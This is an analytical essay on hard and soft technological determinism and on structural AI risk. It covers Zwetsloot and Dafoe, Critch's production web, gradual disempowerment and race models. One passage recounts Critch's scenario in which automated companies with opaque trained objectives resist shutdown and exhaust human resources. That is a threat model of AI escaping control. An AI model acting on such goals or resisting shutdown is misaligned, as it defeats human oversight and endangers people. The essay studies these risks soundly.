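# Hard and soft technological determinism, and which of them structural AI risk claims require

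## What do hard and soft technological determinism mean?

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops with some independence of human choice, or that it shapes the societies that use it, or both. The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx's writing on mills and steam engines, and it now includes artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that AI could do great harm even if nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions, because it changes the incentives and constraints under which people compete and make decisions. This is called structural AI risk, and some critics consider this argument deterministic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually brings on catastrophe, treats the limits of technological determinism as a major reason to doubt that events will unfold as those scenarios suggest. How serious this criticism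 is depends on what "determinism" means, and scholars have used the word for claims of very different strength.

### The autonomy claim and the shaping claim

In *Introductory essay* (1999), the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman split determinism into a theory of technology and a theory of society. The first, the autonomy claim, is that technology develops along a path that people do little to choose. The second, the shaping claim, is that technology brings about social outcomes. Each claim has a hard version, in which the path or outcome stays the same whatever people choose, and a soft version, in which technology makes some paths or outcomes more likely but choice and context still matter.

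The French thinker Jacques Ellul stated the hard claim about autonomy bluntly, writing that technology "ultimately depends only on itself". The Frailest Thing's *leo marx and jacques ellul on technological determinism* (2011) contrasts this line with a historian's defence of human agency. A person can hold the hard view about technology's autonomy without holding the hard view about how technology shapes society, or the reverse.

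The popular picture of the computer revolution is close to hard determinism about both autonomy and shaping. In this picture, microchips improve on a schedule that resembles a law of nature (Moore's law, on which the number of components on a leading chip doubles in a fixed period), and people have to live in whatever world results. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took a hard position on autonomy and a soft one on shaping. He thought that productive technology advances in one fixed order, and that it influences social relations without fully determining them.

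Nuclear power can illustrate the opposite pairing. Someone could believe that commercial pressure makes plutonium-fuelled reactors likely but that a country can still refuse them, and that any country which accepts them must become a police state to keep the fuel from thieves. That person would be soft on autonomy and hard on shaping. MacKenzie and Wajcman report a milder argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner, that reliance on plutonium may increase the pressure for state surveillance. This is a soft shaping claim. MacKenzie and Wajcman also note that the modest recycling of spent fuel up to 1999 had led to no restrictions on civil liberties.

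The historian Thomas Hughes took the soft position on both. His idea of "technological momentum", as summarized in The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, is that social forces explain the behaviour of a young technical system fairly well, but a mature system has gathered so much inertia that determinism explains it better. Inertia makes a system hard, but not impossible, to redirect.

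### What stays fixed when choices vary

The test of hardness is a thought experiment: keep the technology, vary what people choose, and see whether the outcome moves. Write T for the presence of a technology, O for a social outcome, and c for any course of action open to the people concerned. A hard shaping claim is then

P(O | T, c) = 1, for every c.

A soft shaping claim is only

P(O | T) > P(O | no T), other things equal.

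A soft claim is about the difference between a world that has the technology and a similar world that lacks it. A hard claim is that the outcome would be the same across many worlds that all have the technology. The soft claim needs the phrase "other things equal" because societies that adopt a technology often differ in other ways from societies that don't, and a correlation between the technology and the outcome would also reflect those differences.

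The hard and soft claims need very different evidence. The historian Lynn White attributed feudalism to the stirrup, which let a rider fight at full force without falling off. Mounted combat of this kind was expensive, and White argued that society reorganised itself around a landed class of warriors to pay for it. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. That one case refutes the hard claim but barely weakens the soft one, because the stirrup may still have made feudalism more likely among the Franks, where trade had declined and land was the only reliable source of wealth. To settle the soft claim, a historian would have to compare many societies with and without stirrups, or trace the mechanism closely in a few of them.

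"Soft" describes the kind of claim, not the size of the effect. The inequality holds for a technology that raises the chance of a war from 1% to 2%, and also for one that raises it from 10% to 95%. Readers who take "soft" to mean "weak" will underestimate the second effect.

Whether a claim is hard or soft also depends on whose choices can vary. A single company may be unable to change an outcome that all companies could easily change by acting together. A claim that looks hard when only one actor's choices vary may turn out to be soft when coordinated action is included. The claim is therefore not fully defined until the writer states whose choices can vary and whether they can coordinate.

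Claims that technology develops autonomously also come in hard and soft versions. On the hard version, the same technologies would arrive in the same order even if inventors, firms and governments wanted quite different things. On the soft version, existing knowledge, equipment and money make some next steps more likely than others.

Both hard and soft technological determinism differ from metaphysical determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Even if metaphysical determinism is true, choices are among the causes of what happens, so a king's decision can lead to a war that would not have happened had he chosen otherwise. Someone can accept metaphysical determinism and still think that technology has little influence on history. A hard technological determinist can accept that chance plays a role almost anywhere, including in who builds the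 first steam engine and when, as long as industrial society eventually follows.

The labels come from the free-will debate, which has caused some confusion. In *The dilemma of determinism*, the philosopher William James used "hard determinism" for the doctrine that openly embraces fatality and necessity. He used "soft determinism" for the doctrine that accepts the same necessity but calls it freedom, and he thought it a "quagmire of evasion". Heilbroner took the phrase "soft determinism" from James but used it approvingly, to mean a weaker causal claim about machines rather than a gentler name for necessity.

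### From the hand-mill to a continuum

Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Read literally, this is a hard shaping claim. MacKenzie (1984) points out in *Marx and the Machine* that Marx made the remark as an aside, in a discussion of the concepts of economics. He also doubts the history, because feudal lords seem to have tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of central watermills, which brought them larger dues. The remark also fits badly with *Capital*, where Marx argued that social relations shaped the machinery of large-scale industry. Marx is a technological determinist only if his "forces of production" are the same as technology, but he counted human labour, with its skill and conscious purpose, among those forces. Some of his followers did equate the two. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik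 theorist, wrote that the development of technology determines the form of society.

In 1967 Heilbroner asked whether the mill remark has any empirical content. He first argued that technologies appear in a fixed order, with the steam-mill following the hand-mill, because the technical conquest of nature has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". As evidence, he noted that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most technical steps are small (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can foresee in outline what technology will do decades ahead. He explained this order by the limits on what an age knows and what its industries can make. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. A steam engine that produced power economically was not possible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders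 with tolerable accuracy, which required a machine-tool industry and a stock of capital.

Heilbroner called this only a prima facie case, but the evidence still does not show that technology advances along a single "grand avenue." It supports the claim that some technologies must come before others. If a society must master steam before hydroelectric power, it does not follow that a society with steam will go on to hydroelectric power, or that nobody could have found another route. Heilbroner partly conceded this by restricting the sequence to societies that want to develop a technology of production.

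Heilbroner was more careful about social effects. He thought a technology requires a certain labour force and kind of supervision but does not determine the political order. Craftsmen could work a hand-mill at home on their own schedule, while the steam-mill needed less skilled operatives who came to the factory and kept to its timetable. But the Soviet Union, which proclaimed itself socialist, had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner therefore thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He was sure only that the computer age would bring the technician and the bureaucrat, and could not tell whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar.

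Heilbroner also qualified the theory with social conditions. Only some societies pursue invention, and rewards steer its direction. Interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England, where governments and buyers showed little interest, but succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. A machine that saves labour will find few buyers where labour is cheap. He ended by confining technological determinism to one epoch, that of "high capitalism and low socialism", in which markets and science drive technical change and the agencies that might control it are still rudimentary. On this view, determinism describes a condition that a society can enter, and can leave by building up public control, rather than an inescapable law of history.

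The vocabulary settled into its present form with *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of thirteen essays edited by the historian Merritt Roe Smith and his colleague Leo Marx. At the hard end of the editors' scale, as the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)* summarise it, technology itself has the power to bring about change. At the soft end, technology has its effects as one part of a social, economic, political and cultural matrix. The volume reprints Heilbroner's essay alongside a new chapter in which he moved further toward the soft end. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, the communication scholars Paragas and Lin extend the scale into a single continuum of technological and social determinism, on which a writer can take any position between "technology drives society" and "society drives technology".

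### A strict definition and a moderate one

In the same 1994 collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber wanted to narrow the term "technological determinism", which he found people using in three senses. In the normative sense, a society comes to judge technology only by efficiency and productivity and stops asking ethical or political questions about it, so technology appears to run by itself. In the unintended-consequences sense, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls. The nomological sense (from the Greek for "law") is the much stronger claim that laws connect technological causes to social effects, so a given state of technology allows only one social future.

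Bimber then read the phrase "technological determinism" literally. A view is deterministic only if it holds that something other than human will fixes the course of events, and technological only if that something is technology. The normative sense fails because the real cause it describes is an attitude, which people could drop. The unintended-consequences sense fails because an effect can be unexpected without being inevitable; if anything, effects that nobody can predict count against a lawlike sequence. Only the nomological sense meets both conditions, and Bimber thought that a theory of history that met its demands would be implausible. According to The Frailest Thing, he advised dropping the language of determinism from debates about technology's social effects.

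In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who traces technology's power over societies to military and economic competition, complained that "technological determinism" had become mainly a critic's term for dismissing claims without examining them. His moderate definition applies the term to claims that place greater emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Determinism is then a matter of degree, and one historian can be more of a determinist than another without believing in any law of history. Dafoe also thought that determinists and their opponents may both be right at different scales of analysis. For example, a close study of one workshop will show people making choices throughout, while a survey of several centuries may show a trend that none of those choices altered.

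Most of the later argument about AI depends on which definition is used. Hardly anyone is a technological determinist by Bimber's definition, so refuting determinism in that sense refutes very few people's views. Dafoe's definition covers many people, probably including most of those who expect AI to change how states and firms compete, but the label then only describes their view and gives no reason to think it wrong. Critics make a mistake when they call a view determinist by Dafoe's definition and then refute determinism as Bimber defines it. MacKenzie and Wajcman avoid this mistake. They reject the autonomy claim and are critical of simple cause-and-effect accounts, but they say explicitly that the failure of hard determinism does not rule out soft determinism.

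Recent writing on AI is less consistent. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) defines determinism strictly, as the theory that technology follows its own logic of efficiency and acts on society from outside, and finds it in the common habit in computing of treating an AI-shaped future as inevitable. The strict definition fits that habit, because calling a future inevitable is a hard determinist claim. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Dafoe but states the strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. A footnote then widens the term to cover any way of building scenarios that gives priority to technical momentum. A forecaster can give technical momentum a lot of weight and still believe that people could choose otherwise, so an argument that refutes the strong form may not refute the forecast.

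### Artefacts, systems and structure

Part of the disagreement is about the word "technology". It can mean an artefact, a made thing such as a mill or a microchip, or it can mean a sociotechnical system, which is the artefact together with the operators, skills, rules, firms and supply lines that make it work. The steam-mill of 1850 was a system in this sense, while Hero's steam toy was only an artefact. It is easier to believe that systems shape society than that artefacts do, but the claim about systems is also less determinist, because a system includes people who do some of the shaping.

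Leo Marx objected to the slide from one meaning to the other in *Technology* (2010), in a passage that The New Atlantis quoted in reply to the book *What Technology Wants*. His example was the common claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed the economy of the American South and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He argued that this wording treats the machine as an agent and draws attention away from the economic and political relations among people that caused the upheaval.

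His complaint is fair as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that the machine made no difference. The distinction between structure and agency helps to explain what difference it made. Agency is people's capacity to make choices that change what happens. Structure is the incentives, constraints and relations among actors that shape what each of them does, whatever their motives and skill. A cotton grower might prefer to keep his hired pickers, for example. If his neighbours buy the machine, their costs fall, and the price of cotton falls with them. He can still refuse to buy it, but he may then go bankrupt. The machine has changed his situation, though only through other people's decisions in the market, and nobody chose the overall result. Heilbroner had something like this in mind when he wrote that under the market system technology took on the look of an "impersonal diffuse 'force'".

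MacKenzie, drawing on the critic Raymond Williams, notes that an older sense of "to determine", to set bounds or limits, suits such cases. People act within the limits and can push against them, as Marx held when he wrote that people make their own history in circumstances they did not choose. A structural explanation in this sense allows that people have agency and explains why so many of them use it in the same way. It also shows what could change the outcome. If the growers could bargain together, or if the state taxed the machine, the same man with the same preferences would face different options.

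## What do structural AI risk claims say?

The cotton grower who must buy the picking machine or go bankrupt has done nothing wrong, and the machine works as its makers intended. Writers on structural AI risk think AI could do great harm in a similar way. They include Allan Dafoe, who gave a moderate definition of determinism in 2015. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI's dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended.

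They complained that people who think in these terms look only at "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. But a technology can raise the risk of harm much earlier, by changing people's incentives. On one disputed reading of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables hurried governments into mobilising, even though the railways worked as intended.

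### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI changes structure, and also how structure changes the way people build and use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack, called a "second strike", so states hide and protect their missiles, submarines and command systems. AI might improve data collection and processing enough for one state to find and destroy weapons that used to be safe. A rival that fears losing its arsenal then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. Any war that followed might involve no AI system, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". They also mentioned hacking, where AI may help attackers more than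 defenders, and markets, where it may favour companies that are already large.

They used the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to illustrate how structure affects AI. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but career and market pressures had given the existing ones a reason to accept more danger.

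*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) calls cases like the nuclear one "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI" and cases like the Uber crash "AI risks with structural causes". In its other examples, structural causes often work alongside other causes. For instance, researchers who want publications and prestige may release a language model that other people use for mass misinformation. The incentive to publish is structural, but somebody still has to spread the misinformation. Only some of the examples, such as the loss of privacy as AI makes surveillance more rewarding, require no malice or incompetence.

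In practice, AI and society often influence each other. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, therefore added a category for "deleterious feedback loops". Companies that fear losing an AI race release systems early and may neglect safety. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset put more public money into it, which makes the companies race harder. Kilian finds a similar loop between states. China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased Western distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. Those restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chip production.

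Kilian traces such loops to three drivers (trust, power and incentives) and follows them from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. He admits that sorting the cases is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others. His evidence is mostly illustrative. For instance, he reports that people widely believe recommendation algorithms helped decide the Brexit referendum, which is much weaker than showing that they did. Kilian proposes simulations and scenario exercises to study the loops properly, so his paper is better read as identifying mechanisms to investigate than as measuring them.

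### When one actor behaves differently

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structure from agency by asking what would happen if a single actor were different. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines changing a criminal's motives or cutting off his access to the technology, and someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Either change would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Someone who takes the structural perspective, however, assumes that "in many situations the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" by changing one agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

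The words "many" and "basically" limit this claim considerably, and it fits some of its own examples better than others. If Uber's engineers had left the brake on, the victim would probably have lived, so that death depended on what a few people chose. But the general risk that some company under similar pressure would make a similar trade-off would have stayed about the same. In the nuclear case there may be only two rivals, and restraint by one could lower the risk of war considerably. The claim is most convincing where there are many actors and any one can take another's place.

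*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) turned the thought experiment into a definition. The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by fixing one system. This is stricter than the 2019 wording, which was about the level of risk in a situation, not whether a particular harm would still have happened. The Uber crash probably does not meet this stricter definition.

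AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to explain why changing one actor might achieve so little in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He described processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that such processes are easier to understand in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer, than in terms of particular firms.

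Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web". Competing firms sell software that can do managers' jobs, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they trade increasingly with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside their network. Governments struggle to follow what they are doing, and because the companies supply cheap goods, nobody can easily make a legal case against them. By the time people understand that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In one retelling, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate instead of losing their customers, but the ending stays the same. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure,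 which keeps rewarding faster production whoever supplies it.

The retellings illustrate what a robust process would look like, but they are not evidence that real economies behave this way, because an author can give several stories the same ending. Competition alone also cannot explain the story's outcome, since a fully automated company whose software faithfully served its owners would still produce things for people. Critch has to add that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which turn out to conflict with what humans need. The production web therefore depends partly on structure and partly on AI systems that do not do what their owners want.

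If changing one actor does little, policy has to change the behaviour of many actors together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that researchers should spend more time on "collective norms and institutions for AI". Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose rules and liability on every company, and the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Binding countries is harder because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, an American defence policymaker, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. An agreement to prevent this would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring compliance and credible punishment for violations.

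Shah and colleagues also left structural risks out of their plan because they thought these risks often require new norms or institutions, so a single developer can do little about them. Critch thought that fixing particular systems and easing competitive pressure were both valuable, and arguably both necessary.

### A category or a perspective?

People who use the term "structural risk" disagree about whether it names a class of risks. Clarke and Whittlestone said that it is primarily a perspective, a way of examining how incentives contribute to any risk, including risks of misuse and accident. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but a researcher can still ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it.

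David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, recommended their post as a primer but made the kind of claim they had warned against. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural, "like climate change". He mainly objected to dividing risks into accident and misuse. He thought "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. In his view, almost nobody wants that, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

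Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the terms. Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them anyway. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if nobody had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted to keep a word for outcomes that an AI's designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. He agreed, though, that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries each used AI to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their designers intended, and he would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

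Shah seems right to worry about how people hear the word, but a structural explanation does not settle who is to blame. Uber's engineers were under pressure, and they also decided to turn off a brake. Clarke came to doubt that the label was useful, calling it an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction" in a reply to a comment on the 2022 post. Clarke preferred to say that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

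Larger surveys of AI risk still use separate categories, while acknowledging that the categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Systemic risk is close to structural risk, but it classifies harms by how widely people use AI, whereas structural accounts classify them by the incentives at work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is closer to the structural accounts, listing AI races as the "environmental/structural cause" of catastrophe alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AI.

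### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger (2025), gives the most detailed argument that structural pressures could end in catastrophe. It assumes that AI improves gradually and that AI systems make no coordinated attempt to take power. The argument has six steps.

1. Large societal systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, at present broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
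2. Two things keep these systems in line with human interests. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
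5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for example, and the regulation then brings it more economic power.
6. If the systems drift further and further, especially if they drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events. They might then be unable even to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

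Much of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so the economy has mostly consisted of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and similar income instead of taxes and tend to depend less on their citizens. They expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to have similarly little reason to represent its people. The comparison supports the direction of their argument but not its full extent, because even an oil-rich dictatorship needs human soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. No society has yet done without human labour, so history can't confirm the later steps of the argument.

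"Gradual Disempowerment" makes strong claims about competition. It says that decision-makers who resist pressures to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Companies "will face intense competitive pressure to adopt and delegate authority to these systems", and states that rely on humans for defence or economic planning may lose ground to rivals that do not.

They also describe incentives that don't depend on rivals. Companies can copy and retrain an AI system far more easily than they can train a new employee, and the law places fewer costs on AI than on human workers. Rulers may prefer AI officials, which do not take bribes or build up power of their own. Workers have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes replacement more likely. The harm can come about without a plot, "simply by individuals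 and institutions following their local incentives".

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed what was happening and used the state to protect themselves, this could move the problem instead of solving it. If governments tax AI companies and pay citizens an income, citizens keep some purchasing power, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. The argument is plausible as a warning, but it does not show that redistribution must fail. A state with strong courts and elections might keep its promises long after it stopped needing its citizens' taxes.

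*Gradual Disempowerment* ends by proposing better ways to measure human influence, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It also suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues progressively, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. It predicts that limits on AI's influence will "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that alone gives up AI's benefits may fall behind. The paper acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", but it also states the belief that "it is currently possible to intervene".

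According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, sometimes without saying so, that technological progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but it is weaker against the six steps, because the third begins with an "if". Someone who expects AI progress to stall can still agree about what would follow if AI replaced most human labour. To conclude that disempowerment will happen, one must also show that AI will become good enough to replace people in nearly every role and that companies and states will use it that way.

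### Four claims of rising strength

These authors make claims of quite different strength, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Four claims cover most of the range.

The possibility claim is that AI can raise the risk of harm through structure even without misuse or malfunction. All of these writers on structural risk accept it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the damage in their examples could occur "even if no accidents take place and no one obviously misuses the technology". One credible mechanism is enough to establish the possibility claim, which doesn't specify how likely the harm is.

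The robustness claim is that in many situations the risk stays about the same if any one actor behaves differently. In the notation used earlier, with T for the technology and O for the outcome, write a for one actor's conduct, a′ for some other conduct by the same actor, and r for what everyone else does. The claim is then

P(O | T, a, r) ≈ P(O | T, a′, r), in many situations.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume this claim, Shah and colleagues build a version of it into their definition, and Critch proposes competitive pressure as the mechanism behind it. The robustness claim can be true whether the risk is high or low. For example, it holds if the chance of catastrophe is 1% whatever any single company does. Because the formula keeps r fixed, it does not show what would happen if many actors changed together.

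The default claim is that without coordinated action, structural pressures will probably lead to catastrophe. It does not follow from the robustness claim, and it could be true even if the robustness claim were false. This would be the case if catastrophe were likely but one dominant company could prevent it by stopping.

Fewer authors go this far, and those who do mostly hedge. Kulveit and colleagues say only that incremental progress "poses a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment", though the sentence about displacing those who resist suggests a stronger claim. They quote a later estimate by Critch of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, which is just short of "probably". In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a contributor to the gradual disempowerment work wrote that the outcome "is not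 guaranteed, but I think it could be more likely than not". Krueger uses the word "default" to describe reckless and negligent deployment in the absence of regulation, which may not end in catastrophe. The figures are personal judgements and are not based on a model or data set.

None of these structural authors makes the inevitability claim, which is that the outcome will come about whatever anyone does, even if people coordinate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to treaties that rival nations used to hold off the destabilising effects of new technologies, at least for a while. Critch calls the problems in his stories "tractable", though he does not try to prove it. Krueger thinks that with effective coordination people could forgo dangerous AI more or less indefinitely, and the essay for Imagining the Digital Future calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Even Kulveit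 and colleagues, who see no adequate plan yet, list actions that governments and researchers could take.

Kulveit and colleagues describe something close to inevitability at a later stage. They argue that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", because people who had lost their economic and political power would also have lost the usual means of regaining it. On their account, what people do before then can still determine whether they reach that stage.

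## How can a technology change behaviour without dictating it?

A technology can leave every option open and still change what people do, because it changes how much they gain or lose by choosing each one. The cotton grower was free to refuse the picking machine, but he would probably have gone bankrupt. A hypothetical example with two AI developers shows this more precisely, because the reader can change any number in it and see how the outcome changes.

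### Two developers and one market

Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. Each chooses to be careful, testing its systems at length before release, or to be fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it takes a share s and its careful rival gets the rest. Being fast also causes accidents. Each fast developer adds an expected loss of 1 for itself and 1 for its rival, so when both are fast they lose 2 each.

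If s is 0.55, a fast developer wins few extra customers. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 5 by being careful and 4.5 by being fast (5.5 in sales, less 1 for its own accidents). Against a fast rival, it earns 3.5 by being careful and 3 by being fast. Being careful earns more whatever the rival does, so a developer that cares only about its earnings will choose it.

Now suppose the technology changes and s rises to 0.9. Perhaps the new systems improve as people use them, so the developer that releases first soon has the better product. Against a careful rival, a developer now earns 8 by being fast and 5 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 3 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Both developers therefore hurry and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 5 by being careful together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has become greedier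 or less competent, and a hasty release is no more dangerous than before.

| Situation | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.55 | careful 5, fast 4.5 | careful 3.5, fast 3 |
| s = 0.9 | careful 5, fast 8 | careful 0, fast 3 |
| s = 0.9, with a penalty of 4 on being fast | careful 5, fast 4 | careful 0, fast −1 |

The gain from being fast is 10s − 6, less any penalty, whatever the rival does. Without a penalty, being fast is therefore the better choice once s is above 0.6. A penalty of 4, such as a fine or liability for accidents, makes being careful the better choice again, as would any penalty above 3. If both developers respond by being careful, neither incurs the penalty. A promise to be careful would be much less reliable, because each developer could gain 3 by breaking it.

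Real people do not always choose the option that pays best. They misjudge the payoffs, or they care about other things. A common way to allow for this is a logistic rule, in which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage. If g is the gain from being fast and the slope of the rule is 1, then

P(fast) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

At s = 0.55, g is −0.5 and a developer's chance of going fast against a careful rival is 0.38. At s = 0.9, g is 3 and the chance is 0.95, or 0.27 with the penalty. If the two developers choose independently, raising s from 0.55 to 0.9 without the penalty raises the chance that both go fast from about 14% to 91%. This effect is very large but soft, because a hard effect would require a probability of 1 under every course of action, including a government imposing the penalty.

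These probabilities depend on the slope, which is invented, like the other numbers. For people who care less about money, with a slope of 0.2, the same technical change raises the chance only from 0.48 to 0.65. With a very steep slope, the chances approach 0 and 1, so people who care only about profit would behave almost as a hard determinist expects, though even they would slow down if they faced the penalty.

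### When one developer is conscientious

Suppose s is 0.9, there is no penalty, and one developer decides to be careful on principle. Its fast rival takes 90% of the market and earns 8, while the careful developer earns 1 from sales and loses it to the rival's accidents. But its decision halves total accident losses, from the 4 that two fast developers would cause to 2. So the robustness claim, that the risk stays about the same if any one actor behaves differently, is false in this market, even though the incentive to hurry is strong.

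The claim becomes true if somebody replaces the careful developer. A company that earns nothing may close, or its investors may sell its computers to an entrant. If the entrant is fast, accident losses return to 4, and the careful developer has only delayed them. To establish robustness, a researcher must therefore show both that companies feel pressure to hurry and that somebody else has the money, staff and equipment to take over from a company that holds back. The more it costs to enter a market, the less safe it is to assume such a replacement exists. Having many developers can have a similar effect. Among a hundred equal developers, one developer's restraint would remove only about 1% of the accidents even if nobody took its place.

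### Races to build a risky technology

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem with any number of teams, all trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

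In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and runs from 0 to 1. Even at maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success and a disaster equally bad, so no team prefers a disaster to losing.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth its safety level times e, because it replaces a rival's success. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and it has now made that win more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

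safety level = µ / (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus this level. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, it is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. These percentages follow from the chosen parameters and are not forecasts.

A high µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so teams have little reason to skimp on safety. When µ is close to zero, taking risks is almost the only way to win, and teams take no precautions at all. Teams with the same aims can therefore be completely safe or almost certain to cause a disaster, depending on how far the technology rewards skill over risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ itself but could direct research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also recommended building trust between teams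 and encouraging them to merge.

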